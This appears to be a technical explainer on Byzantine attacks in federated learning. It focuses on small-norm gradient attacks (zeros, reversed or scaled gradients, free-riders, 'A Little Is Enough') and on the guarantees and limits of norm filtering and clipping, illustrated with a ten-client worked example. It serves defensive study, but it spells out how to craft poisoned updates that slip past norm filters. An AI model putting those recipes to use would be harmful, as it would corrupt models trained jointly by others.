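# Small-norm gradient attacks on federated learning and the limits of norm filtering

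## How federated learning combines updates, and what a malicious client can send

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the clients that own them, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the shared model to the clients, each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change, and the server combines the proposed changes and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photos people take and the messages they type are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

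The effect of one malicious client depends on how many clients there are. Avent and colleagues say a phone network can have up to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in a typical training round. When the clients are organisations, there are typically between 2 and 100, and most take part in every round. In both settings, the server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check an update by recomputing it and has to evaluate the client by the vector it receives.

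### One round of training

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Each client i has a loss function Fᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits that client's data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. In the simplest version of federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, a round with m clients goes like this:

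1. The server sends the current θ to the clients.
2. Each client computes the gradient gᵢ of its own loss at θ, using only its own data, and sends gᵢ back.
3. The server averages what it received: ḡ = (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m.
4. The server moves the model against the average, θ ← θ − ηḡ, where η is the step size (or learning rate), a small positive number.

By Avent and colleagues' figures, a typical phone application needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds, spread over one to ten days.

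McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it holds. Step 3 uses equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple, and much of the work on attacks also uses equal weights. In their better-known variant, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), each client takes several gradient steps of its own before reporting back, and the server in effect combines the changes the clients made to the model. Either way, the server gets one vector per client per round, called the client's *update*. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the updates into one step. The *norm* of an update g, written ‖g‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the update (3, 4) has norm 5.

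Some deployments add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The sum is not enough to rank updates by norm, which requires the individual vectors or at least their lengths.

### What a Byzantine client may send

Research on robust training uses the term Byzantine failure, taken from distributed computing, for any arbitrary departure from a client's intended behaviour. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) includes both deliberate attacks and temporary malfunctions in this category. An honest client computes the gradient that the protocol prescribes and sends it. A Byzantine client, or attacker for short, may send any vector. The fraction of attackers among the m clients is α.

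A malicious client can also send nothing, in which case the server treats the missing update as the zero vector in the model of *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017). The threat model in *Fall of Empires* (2019) lets the set of malicious clients change from one round to the next.

Researchers usually assume that attackers know a great deal. Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and the updates of all the other clients, and that they can coordinate. More recent work on defences, such as *ProDiGy* (2025) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), makes similar assumptions. Some of this is realistic, because the server broadcasts the model to every client. Knowing the honest updates is less realistic, since a client ordinarily sees only its own. Researchers assume it because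 a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands a less-informed one. The assumption matters for norms in particular because, as Avent and colleagues point out, attackers with this knowledge can give their updates about the same magnitude and variance as honest ones, which makes them hard to detect.

The assumption about numbers, by contrast, favours the server. Attackers must be a minority, α < 1/2, because no algorithm can guarantee anything when half or more of the clients are hostile. Even then, a server that samples clients at random will sometimes draw mostly attackers. With two attackers among ten clients, a random draw of three includes both one time in fifteen. To avoid this, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) had every client take part in every round of their experiments in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*.

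When some clients are attackers, the standard goal is to minimise the average loss of the honest clients alone, rather than of all m clients, because an attacker's "loss" is meaningless. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) states this goal formally. The server has to approach this minimum without knowing which clients are honest.

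### Why one long vector defeats the average

Plain averaging fails this test against a single attacker. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and nine of them are honest and each send a gradient of 2. If the tenth did the same, the average would be 2, and with a step size of 0.1 the parameter would fall by 0.2. Now let the tenth client want the average to come out at −50. The honest updates sum to 18, so it sends −518:

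(18 − 518)/10 = −50.

The parameter rises by 5, which is 25 times as far as honest updates would have moved it, and in the wrong direction. The attacker can repeat this in the next round with any target.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a rule forms a weighted sum of the updates with fixed non-zero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can make the output equal any vector U. The attacker subtracts the other clients' weighted updates from U, divides the result by its own weight, and sends that. It needs to know the other updates only to hit U exactly. A client that doesn't know them, or whose software has overflowed, can still ruin the step by sending a large enough vector. Adding clients doesn't help much. With 1,000 clients, 999 of which send 2, the attacker can bring the average to −50 by sending −51,998.

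But this attack is detectable, because its update of −518 is 259 times as long as any honest one. The update has to be long to move the average far, since a vector of norm R contributes at most R/m to it. If no update in this example could be longer than 2, the attacker could contribute at most 0.2 to the average in either direction. Norm filters are appealing because they remove the most destructive attack by discarding the longest updates before combining the rest. They require computing only one number per client, but they do not remove attacks made of short vectors.

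### How long honest updates are

This kind of filter works well only if honest updates have similar lengths, and often they don't. The main reason is *heterogeneous data*, or client datasets drawn from different distributions (also called "non-IID" data). Such data are normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues note that a phone's data reflect how one person uses it, and no single user is representative of the population.

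Clients with different data can send updates with different norms, because the gradient roughly measures how much the model would have to change to fit a client's data. The worse the model predicts those data, the larger the errors and the gradient. In *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection Methodology For Efficient Federated Learning* (Balivada, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the server sorts clients by the size of the update to the model's final layer. It takes a small update as a sign that the model already fits that client's data, and sends clients with large updates back for more training. The paper reports accuracy up to 47% higher than earlier selection methods. This is some evidence that the norm carries information about a client's data, though only for one layer, and the procedure also differed from the earlier methods in other ways. It also suggests that a large update may come from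 the client the model most needs to learn from.

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, tracked the distribution of update norms while training models on six public federated tasks with 100 clients per round. Their ranges run from the lowest value of the 10th percentile during training to the highest value of the 90th. The range was 0.75 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100, an image-classification task, and 0.25 to 3.6, a factor of about 14, on a text task built from Shakespeare's plays. On one of the two tasks built from Stack Overflow posts, it was 16 to 135. These ranges reflect both differences between clients and drift over time, and they describe FedAvg updates, which accumulate several local steps. Still, no single cut-off could suit all six tasks. Because the lower figure for each task is a 10th percentile, roughly one honest client in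 ten fell below it in the round that set it.

Updates tend to get shorter as training approaches a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. In *Adap DP-FL*, Fu, Chen and Han (2022) plotted gradient norms on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images. The norms varied between clients and rounds while falling towards a small value. In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) rely on this shrinkage when they reset their limit on gradient size every round. An update that would look suspiciously short in round 10 may therefore be ordinary in round 1,000.

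However, the individual gradients may not go to zero even when their average does. If different models fit different clients' data best, the clients' gradients at the compromise model are non-zero but cancel when averaged.

### A running example with ten clients

A model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show all of this. Ten clients train it, two of them attackers, so m = 10 and α = 0.2. Each of the eight honest clients has the loss ½(θ − c)², where c is the parameter value that best fits its data. Six have c = 0 and two have c = 10. The two with c = 10 have unusual data, for example because they speak an uncommon dialect but use the same keyboard app as everyone else.

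An honest client's gradient is θ − c, where c is the value that best fits its data, so the gradient's norm is the distance between the current model and c. The eight clients' values average (6 × 0 + 2 × 10)/8 = 2.5, so the average gradient is θ − 2.5 and the honest optimum is θ = 2.5. Without the minority's gradients, the optimum would be 0.

| Current θ | Gradient of each of the six (c = 0) | Gradient of each of the two (c = 10) | Honest average |
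|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −2.5 |

If the server could average only the honest updates, each round would multiply the distance between θ and the optimum, 2.5, by 1 − η. With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 10, that distance falls from 7.5 to about 2.6 after ten rounds and about 0.04 after fifty. Over those fifty rounds, the norms of the majority's updates fall from 10 to about 2.5, while those of the minority's rise from 0 to about 7.5. The minority sends the shorter updates until θ drops below 5, and the longer ones after that. At the optimum, its updates are three times as long as the majority's.

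Allouah and colleagues use a standard measure of this kind of disagreement. The clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ, the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is at most G² plus B² times the squared norm of the mean gradient. In the example, the distances are 2.5 for six clients and 7.5 for two at every θ, so the condition holds with B = 0 and G² = (6 × 2.5² + 2 × 7.5²)/8 = 18.75.

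The measure matters because it limits every possible defence. Allouah and colleagues cite a result that, with f attackers among m clients, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below ¼ · f/(m − (2 + B²)f) · G² for the honest clients' average loss, and that no guarantee is possible once the fraction of attackers reaches 1/(2 + B²). A rule's *breakdown fraction* is the smallest fraction of attackers at which it loses its guarantee of progress, so no rule can have a breakdown fraction above 1/(2 + B²). With the example's numbers, this ceiling is one half and the bound on the squared gradient norm is about 1.56, which corresponds to a gradient of 1.25, or a model 1.25 away from the optimum of 2.5. The bound is for the worst problem with this much disagreement, and a good rule might do better on this one. But if an aggregation rule ends up somewhat off 2.5 when two of the ten clients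 are hostile, that doesn't necessarily mean the rule is flawed.

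## What a small-norm attack is, and what it does to a plain average

A filter that removes long updates gives a malicious client a reason to keep its own short. An attack is a *small-norm attack* in a given round if the attackers send something other than the gradients the protocol prescribes, and each of their updates is shorter than more than half of the honest updates in that round. The extreme case is sending the zero vector. The definition does not depend on the direction of the updates or the attackers' motive.

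An update counts as small-norm relative to the other updates in the same round, so the same vector can qualify in one round and not in another. In the running example, an update of norm 3 is small when θ = 10, because six of the eight honest clients send updates of norm 10. When θ = 2.5, those six send updates of norm 2.5, so an update of norm 3 is larger than most.

### The forms it takes

Let μ be the mean of the honest updates in a round. An attacker can send zeros, a scaled-down copy of μ, a short vector pointing against μ, or a short random vector. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three, which are all multiples of μ, with the formula (1 − ζ)μ (the paper uses a different letter). A ζ between 0 and 1 gives a scaled-down gradient, ζ = 1 gives zero, and ζ > 1 gives a reversed vector.

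The reversed form comes from *Fall of Empires*, where it has the name *inner product manipulation*. Every attacker sends

b = −εμ, with ε > 0.

If the inner product between the server's output and the true gradient is negative, a small descent step using that output raises the loss. Earlier defences guaranteed only that the output would stay within some distance of the honest mean. Near an optimum that isn't enough, because the honest mean has a small norm. In one dimension, for example, if the honest mean is 0.1 and the guarantee allows an error of 0.3, the output can be −0.2, which moves the model the wrong way.

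The attackers' update has norm ε‖μ‖. When the honest updates are all equal, ε = 0.5 gives a small-norm attack, with an update half as long as an honest one, and ε = 50 gives a large-norm attack, with an update fifty times as long. An ε below 1 reliably indicates a small-norm attack only when honest updates have similar lengths and directions, which they may not with heterogeneous data. At θ = 5 in the running example, every honest update has norm 5, but the mean is only 2.5 because the minority's gradients partly cancel the majority's. Any ε below 2 therefore gives an update shorter than every honest one. At θ = 0, the six majority clients send 0 and the mean is −2.5, so even ε = 0.5 gives an update of norm 1.25, which is longer than six of the eight honest updates.

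The names and notation of attacks can mislead. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses the (1 − ζ)μ formula with ζ = 1.1. This gives ε = 0.1, a reversed vector a tenth as long as the honest mean, though ζ = 1.1 sounds like a strong attack. In the "zero-gradient attack" in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019), 20 attackers choose their updates so that all the messages, including those of 50 honest clients, add up to zero. Each attacker therefore sends −2.5μ, which is usually a long vector, not a zero vector.

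A random vector can have a large norm even when its coordinates are small, because d coordinates of typical size s give a norm of about s√d. The noise attack that Li and colleagues tested adds Gaussian noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 to every coordinate. On a model with a million parameters, that noise alone would have a norm of about 330. For a random vector of norm 1 on the same model, the attacker has to keep each coordinate around 0.001.

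### Cases close to the line

A free-rider wants the finished model, or a reward for taking part, without contributing any data. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) introduced the idea in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. In the simplest version, which *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) calls plain free-riding, the client returns the global model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. This is a small-norm attack by the definition above, and it affects the server's calculation in the same way as a saboteur's zeros. The motive still helps predict what else the client might do. A free-rider gains from a good model, so it has no reason to send a reversed gradient. It also wants to avoid detection, and a server can easily spot an update of exactly zero. The 2020 paper therefore also studies disguised free-riders, which add random noise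 to imitate the natural variation of honest training. With enough noise, their updates no longer have a small norm.

A client that drops out sends no vector, so there is no norm to compare. The effect on the average depends on how the server counts missing clients. Suppose eight of ten clients report and each sends g. If the server divides by eight, it gets g. If it treats the missing updates as zeros and divides by ten, it gets 0.8g, the same result as if two attackers had sent zeros. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks*, describe a line of work on dropouts in which the server gives clients overlapping data so that it can reconstruct the full gradient when some fail to report. They note that this doesn't suit federated learning, where the server can't copy and reassign private data.

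An honest client sends a short update when the model already fits its data, and this is not an attack. For example, the two clients with unusual data send exactly 0 at θ = 10.

Some training methods make such updates even shorter. In q-fair federated learning, which gives more influence to clients the model serves badly, each client multiplies its gradient by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 1 at θ = 2.5, the ratio of the majority's norms to the minority's goes from 1:3 to 1:27. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that a server receiving only this product can't tell how much of an update's length comes from the loss and how much from the gradient. They are concerned with long honest updates that look malicious, but the same ambiguity affects short ones.

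Attackers can exploit this with the mimic attack, one of the test attacks in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), in which they all resend one honest client's update. If they copy a minority client at θ = 10, the server receives four zeros, two from honest clients and two from a small-norm attack, and it cannot tell which are which from that round's vectors.

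*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that is small in a different sense. For each coordinate j, the attackers estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values and send μⱼ + zσⱼ or μⱼ − zσⱼ. They choose z so that a few honest clients probably lie further from the mean. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, for example, the attackers need two honest clients beyond them to make a majority of 26, and the normal distribution gives a z of about 1.75. A rule based on central values will then tend to select theirs. If clients' data come from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from the clients they control, without seeing anyone else's updates.

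The malicious update is a small distance from the honest mean, but its norm can be anything. Suppose μⱼ = 1 and σⱼ = 2 in every coordinate. (A standard deviation larger than the mean is realistic, according to Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*.) An honest update then has an expected squared length of 1² + 2² = 5 per coordinate. With z = 1.5, an attacker who subtracts zσⱼ from the mean sends −2 in each coordinate, for a squared length of 4 per coordinate, so the update is slightly shorter than a typical honest one. Adding zσⱼ instead gives 4 in each coordinate, for a squared length of 16, and the update is almost twice as long as an honest one. With z = 0.5, subtracting gives the zero vector. The attack is therefore a small-norm attack only for some choices of z and sign.

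### The arithmetic of plain averaging

If the attackers' updates average to b, the server's plain average is

(1 − α)μ + αb.

When the honest updates all equal g and the attackers send −εg, the plain average is (1 − α − αε)g. The table shows the result for several attacks, including the case where two clients in ten are hostile.

| Attackers send | Plain average | With α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5g | (1 − 0.5α)g | 0.9g |
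| 0 | (1 − α)g | 0.8g |
| −0.5g | (1 − 1.5α)g | 0.7g |
| −g | (1 − 2α)g | 0.6g |
| −4g | (1 − 5α)g | 0 |
| −50g | (1 − 51α)g | −9.2g |

The average changes sign only when ε exceeds (1 − α)/α, a threshold that Li and colleagues also derive. It is 4 when α = 0.2 and 1.5 when α = 0.4, and it stays above 1 as long as attackers are a minority. So when honest clients agree, reversed vectors no longer than the honest ones can shorten the step but can't reverse a plain average. With 20 attackers and 50 honest clients, the zero-gradient attack uses ε = 50/20 = 2.5, which is exactly the threshold.

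### Slowing and skewing

A shorter step in the right direction *slows* training, so the model needs more rounds but ends up in the same place. An attack *skews* training if it changes where the model ends up. At the honest optimum μ is zero, so a plain average there is just αb. The optimum therefore moves unless the attackers' updates also average to zero at that point.

Zeros pass this test, and so does any fixed multiple of μ. In the running example, two attackers who send zeros make the average 0.8(θ − 2.5), which is still zero at θ = 2.5. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the optimum shrinks by 8% a round instead of 10%. Starting from θ = 10, that distance is about 0.12 after 50 rounds, compared with 0.04 when the server averages only the honest updates. Training needs about 63 rounds to get as close as it would in 50 without the attack, or about 73 with ε = 0.5. A server that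 knew about the zeros and knew α could cancel their effect by raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.125.

Fraboni and colleagues' results on free-riders agree with this. They model each client's loss as roughly quadratic and prove that, with plain free-riders, federated averaging still converges in expectation to the model that the fair clients would have trained alone, with a variance that grows with the free-riders' share of the declared data. In their experiments with five fair clients, convergence on a text-prediction task built from Shakespeare was only slightly slower when free-riders declared half of all the data. When they declared 90%, training was too slow to reach the optimum in a reasonable number of rounds, though final accuracy was similar because the model reached that level early in training. This slowdown is about what the arithmetic suggests, since zeros from 90% of the clients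 would leave a step a tenth as long as the honest one. Slowing can therefore do real harm when the server can run only a fixed number of rounds.

Short vectors can also skew a plain average if they keep pushing in one direction. Suppose both attackers in the running example send 1 in every round. The average is then 0.8(θ − 2.5) + 0.2, which is zero at θ = 2.25. The attackers can't move the model much further without sending longer updates than most honest clients. If they stay just below the majority's norm, they can push the model down to about 2, the same result as posing as two more majority clients, or up to about 3.33.

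Random vectors that average to zero don't move the end point, but they make the model fluctuate around it. If each attacker sends +1 or −1 at random, θ eventually varies around 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

"A Little Is Enough" skews a plain average because the standard deviation of the honest updates doesn't vanish at the optimum. In the running example it is about 4.33 at every θ. Two attackers who subtract one standard deviation (z = 1) move the end point from 2.5 to about 3.37. At that point their updates have norm 3.46, slightly more than the majority's 3.37, so this isn't a small-norm attack. Averaging dilutes the deviation. With 24% attackers and z = 1.5, the average shifts by only 0.36 standard deviations, and Baruch and colleagues found that plain averaging withstood their attack better than the three robust rules they tried. Even so, on the image-classification task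 CIFAR-10, 20% attackers with z = 1 cut accuracy by 28% under plain averaging.

Researchers disagree about whether short updates are worth filtering out. Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, justify discarding them on the ground that some clients can send "arbitrarily small gradients to bias the learning process", but give no formula for such an attack. Taken literally, this claim is false for a plain average. Attackers whose updates are no longer than r move the average by at most αr from (1 − α)μ, so as r goes to zero, the only effect left is slower learning. For plain averaging, this bound supports Xu and colleagues' view that small gradients do less harm. Their filter accordingly combines a strict upper limit on norms with a loose lower one.

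A small-norm attack can do more damage when the server selects among the updates instead of averaging them all. *Fall of Empires* gives a one-parameter example with six honest gradients, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers who each send −0.1. The attackers' updates have smaller norms than four of the six honest ones. The plain average of all nine is 0.11, about half the honest mean of 0.22, so the model still moves in the right direction but more slowly. Krum, a robust rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. Here it returns −0.1, a step in the wrong direction, because the three attackers' values are identical and lie close to the two smallest honest ones.

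## Filters that discard the largest updates, and what they guarantee

A one-sided norm filter discards only the updates with the largest norms, and it changes only the averaging step of a training round. Researchers have published this rule under three names, with guarantees that rest on different assumptions.

### The filter, step by step

The server first chooses a fraction h to discard, at least as large as the fraction α of attackers it wants to withstand. In each round it then does the following:

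1. It computes the norm ‖gᵢ‖ of each of the m updates.
2. It sorts the updates by norm.
3. It discards the hm longest.
4. It averages the remaining (1 − h)m and moves the model against that average.

In the running example at θ = 10, six honest clients send 10 and the other two honest clients send 0. If both attackers send −518, the plain average is −97.6. A filter with h = 0.2 discards the two attackers' updates, and the remaining updates average 7.5, the same as the honest average.

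Gupta and Vaidya called the rule *norm filtering* in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019). They designed it for clients whose data all satisfy the same unknown linear formula, and extended it to other problems in which a single model minimises every honest client's loss. Their server discards as many updates as there could be attackers (h = α) and sums the rest instead of averaging them, which only rescales the step size. Gupta, Liu and Vaidya applied the same filter to stochastic gradients, which each client estimates from a small random batch of data, in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning using D-SGD and Norm-Based Comparative Gradient Elimination* (2020). They named it *comparative gradient elimination* (CGE). *H-nobs* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls it *norm-based screening* (NBS) and allows h to exceed α.

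The versions differ in how they treat clients that fail to report. In the CGE paper, the server removes such a client. Gupta and Vaidya's server reuses the client's last update, or substitutes a zero vector if the client has never reported. The filter then keeps the zero vector, because no update has a smaller norm.

The rule takes little computation. Computing the norms of m d-dimensional vectors takes O(md) time and sorting the norms takes O(m log m), for a total of O(m(d + log m)). Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several selected updates, compares updates in pairs, which takes O(m²d) time according to Allouah and colleagues. With 40 clients and 431,080 parameters, the filter computes about 17 million squares, while comparing all 780 pairs requires about 336 million.

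The filter also has no length threshold to tune. The server ranks the updates by length in each round, so the cut-off falls as honest updates get shorter. But like most robust rules, the filter needs an upper bound on the number of attackers.

### Clipping shortens long updates instead

Clipping, which is easy to confuse with filtering, keeps every client in the average. With a threshold C, it replaces an update g with

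clip(g) = min(1, C/‖g‖) · g.

An update no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction. For example, with C = 5, the update (30, 40) becomes (3, 4).

Gupta and Vaidya also proposed *norm-cap filtering*, which clips the largest updates instead of discarding them. To handle up to f attackers, the server scales the f longest updates down to the norm of the next longest. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) presents the two rules as comparative gradient elimination and comparative gradient clipping. Gupta and Vaidya informally suggested rescaling every non-zero update to the same norm, too. That would make sorting unnecessary, but it would lengthen short malicious updates along with short honest ones.

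Allouah and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can meet a standard robustness criterion if the server first clips updates to a fixed threshold C. The criterion requires that, for any group of m − f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's mean is at most a constant times the group's average squared distance from that mean. If the updates in a group are identical, the rule must therefore return that same update. But if every client sends the same vector and it is longer than C, clipping shortens every copy, so the output is too short.

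Updates below the threshold cause a different failure. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from the server's current guess, not from zero. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example with clipping radius τ and an initial guess of 0, where every honest client sends 0 and every attacker sends τ/2. The rule clips nothing, so with two attackers among ten clients the output is τ/10 instead of 0. The attackers' updates are shorter than the radius but longer than the honest updates, so this isn't a small-norm attack.

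Allouah and colleagues set the clipping threshold from the updates themselves instead of fixing it in advance. Their server clips the longest ⌊2α(m − f)⌋ updates to the norm of the next longest, then combines all the updates with a robust rule instead of a plain average. With two attackers among ten clients, it clips the three longest updates to the norm of the fourth longest. They prove that a rule that passes the robustness test without clipping still passes with it, with a constant at most three times as large.

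### Why a surviving attacker has limited influence

The case for filtering is that a malicious update can stay in the average only if its norm is no larger than that of some honest update. The server discards the largest updates, at least as many as there are attackers. If a malicious update survives, the server must therefore have discarded an honest update at least as large, which also means that the average is missing an honest client's contribution.

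Gupta and Vaidya explain why this limit can be enough. In their setting, one model θ* minimises every honest client's loss, so all honest gradients shrink to zero as θ approaches θ*. The filter removes the attackers' updates unless they shrink too. At θ*, only malicious updates of zero can pass the filter, so the model doesn't move. Away from θ*, the honest clients' pull towards θ* grows with the distance, and the attackers' push can grow only in proportion to the same distance. If there are few enough attackers, the pull is stronger than the push and the model moves back towards θ*.

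This argument is strongest when honest clients agree. In the running example, honest gradients still have norms of 2.5 and 7.5 at the optimum, so attackers can send fairly large updates without being filtered out, even when training should have finished.

### The NBS lemma

Zhou and colleagues turned the argument into an inequality that doesn't require honest clients to agree. Let G be the filter's output and S any vector to compare it with. Let Δ be the largest distance ‖gᵢ − S‖ for any honest client i. The proof, for h ≥ α, has five steps:

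1. G is the average of the kept updates, so G − S is the average of gᵢ − S over them. By the triangle inequality, ‖G − S‖ is at most the average of ‖gᵢ − S‖ over the kept updates.
2. Each kept honest update contributes at most Δ to that average, by the definition of Δ.
3. For each kept malicious update, the triangle inequality gives ‖gᵢ − S‖ ≤ ‖gᵢ‖ + ‖S‖.
4. By the counting argument, ‖gᵢ‖ is no larger than the norm of some honest update gⱼ. That norm is at most ‖gⱼ − S‖ + ‖S‖, hence at most Δ + ‖S‖. So each kept malicious update contributes at most Δ + 2‖S‖.
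5. The server keeps (1 − h)m updates, of which at most αm are malicious. Averaging the contributions gives ‖G − S‖ ≤ Δ + (2α/(1 − h))‖S‖.

The filter matters only in step 4. Zhou and colleagues set S equal to ∇H, the gradient of the average loss over all m clients, including the gradients the attackers would have sent had they been honest. The result is

‖G − ∇H‖ ≤ (2α/(1 − h))‖∇H‖ + max ‖gᵢ − ∇H‖,

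where the maximum runs over the honest clients. Their 2024 paper states the inequality for any S, so the mean of the honest updates can take the place of ∇H.

The paper uses a three-client example to show that the inequality can be tight. The honest gradients would be 4, 5 and 6, and the client with gradient 5 is the attacker. Then ∇H = 5 and α = h = 1/3, so the right-hand side is 1 × 5 + 1 = 6. The attacker sends −5.98, which has a slightly smaller norm than 6, so the server discards the honest 6. It averages 4 and −5.98 to get −0.99, which is 5.99 away from ∇H. The attacker can bring the error as close to 6 as it likes by sending values closer to −6. The most damaging update here is the one with the largest norm that passes the filter, and it is larger than one of the two honest updates, so this isn't a small-norm attack either.

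The first term of the bound shrinks with the gradient as training converges. Zhou and colleagues regard this as an advantage over rules such as the coordinate-wise median, for which the analysis they cite gives a constant error in every round. They also point out that the lemma doesn't require clients' data to come from one distribution, or honest gradients to follow any particular distribution. The second term depends on how much the honest clients' data differ. It is zero if they all have the same data, but otherwise it may never shrink.

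In the running example, α = h = 0.2, so the coefficient of the first term is 0.5, and the second term is 7.5 at every θ. The error bound is therefore 0.5 × |θ − 2.5| + 7.5. This is smaller than the magnitude of the honest gradient, |θ − 2.5|, only when θ is more than 15 away from the optimum. When θ is closer than that, the lemma doesn't rule out a step in the wrong direction. At θ = 10 it allows any output between −3.75 and 18.75, although attackers can't push the output below 2.5.

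The convergence theorems have the same weakness. For losses that need not be convex, Zhou and colleagues bound the average squared gradient norm over T rounds by a constant plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. With the best choice of the theorem's free parameter, the constant is (σ/(1 − C))², where C = 2α/(1 − h) and σ is an upper limit on how far any client's gradient lies from the mean. In the running example the constant is 15², so in the long run the theorem guarantees only a gradient norm of about 15 or less. The best values of θ for the two groups of clients are only 10 apart, so a model that ignored the minority entirely would satisfy the guarantee. For problems with this much disagreement between clients, no defence can guarantee a gradient norm below 1.25.

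Zhou and colleagues' theorem uses the same σ in every round, so it is useful only if the clients' disagreement stays moderate throughout training. They say their assumption about σ always holds because the distance between a vector and a mean is always finite, but that reasoning applies only to each round separately.

Even when honest clients agree perfectly, the lemma allows an error of C‖∇H‖, and this isn't just slack in the proof. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) considers m − f honest clients who all send x, and f attackers who send anything shorter. CGE discards f copies of x and outputs

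(sum of the attackers' updates + (m − 2f)x)/(m − f),

which can never equal x. CGE therefore fails a version of the robustness test described above, under which clients who agree completely should get exactly what they sent.

### Why attackers must stay below one third

Plain gradient descent makes progress if the error in the gradient is smaller than the gradient itself. The first term of the lemma allows this only if 2α/(1 − h) is below 1, which means 2α + h < 1. Since h is at least α, the attackers' share α must be below one third.

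A proof that stops working at one third doesn't show that the filter does too. Zhou and colleagues settled the matter in their 2024 paper with an example of ten clients, four of them attackers. Number the six honest updates g₅ to g₁₀, from longest to shortest. All four attackers send −g₉. With h = 0.4, the server discards the four longest honest updates and computes

G = (−4g₉ + g₉ + g₁₀)/6.

If g₉ and g₁₀ both equal g, the result is −g/3, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though six of the ten clients are honest. This is a small-norm attack as long as the other four honest updates are longer than g₉.

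The same count works for any α. Suppose every honest client sends g, and the attackers send −g, shortened by a hair so that the filter prefers it. All αm malicious updates survive, along with (1 − h − α)m honest ones, and the output is approximately

G = ((1 − h − 2α)/(1 − h))g.

With h = α, this is 0.5g when 20% of clients are attackers, 0.14g at 30%, and zero at one third. So the filter's breakdown fraction can't exceed one third even when all honest clients have identical data, whereas the general limit for such data is one half.

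The formula also shows that discarding extra updates as a precaution can make this attack more effective. A server that sets h = 0.4 tolerates this attack only if α is below 0.3. With 20% attackers, its output is 0.33g instead of 0.5g.

Norm-capping does better against this attack because it keeps every honest update. Its output is (1 − 2α)g, which has the same direction as g whenever attackers are a minority. Gupta and Vaidya state a general condition for norm-capping under which the limit on the attacker fraction is also one half in the most favourable case, but they defer the proof to a later revision of their manuscript.

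According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier papers that used norm-based screening had put its breakdown fraction at one half. But Gupta and Vaidya's guarantee already required fewer than one third of clients to be attackers. Zhou and colleagues showed that this limit comes from the filter itself, not just from the proof. In their experiments with identically distributed data, the filter's accuracy fell sharply once seven of 20 clients were attackers, which is consistent with this limit.

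### What CGE's theorem requires

For many problems, the proven tolerance is well below one third. Gupta and colleagues guarantee convergence for CGE if

α < λ/(2λ + L).

Here L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the model's parameters change, and λ measures the smallest curvature of the loss. (The paper writes f/n for α and μ for L.) A loss with λ > 0 is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. L is never smaller than λ, so the right-hand side is at most one third.

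A simplified argument without gradient noise shows where the condition comes from. At distance r from the optimum, each honest gradient pulls the model back with strength at least λr, and no honest gradient is longer than Lr. The filter keeps at least m − 2f honest updates, which together pull with at least (m − 2f)λr. The f attackers can push back with at most fLr. The honest pull is stronger if (m − 2f)λ > fL, which rearranges to the condition.

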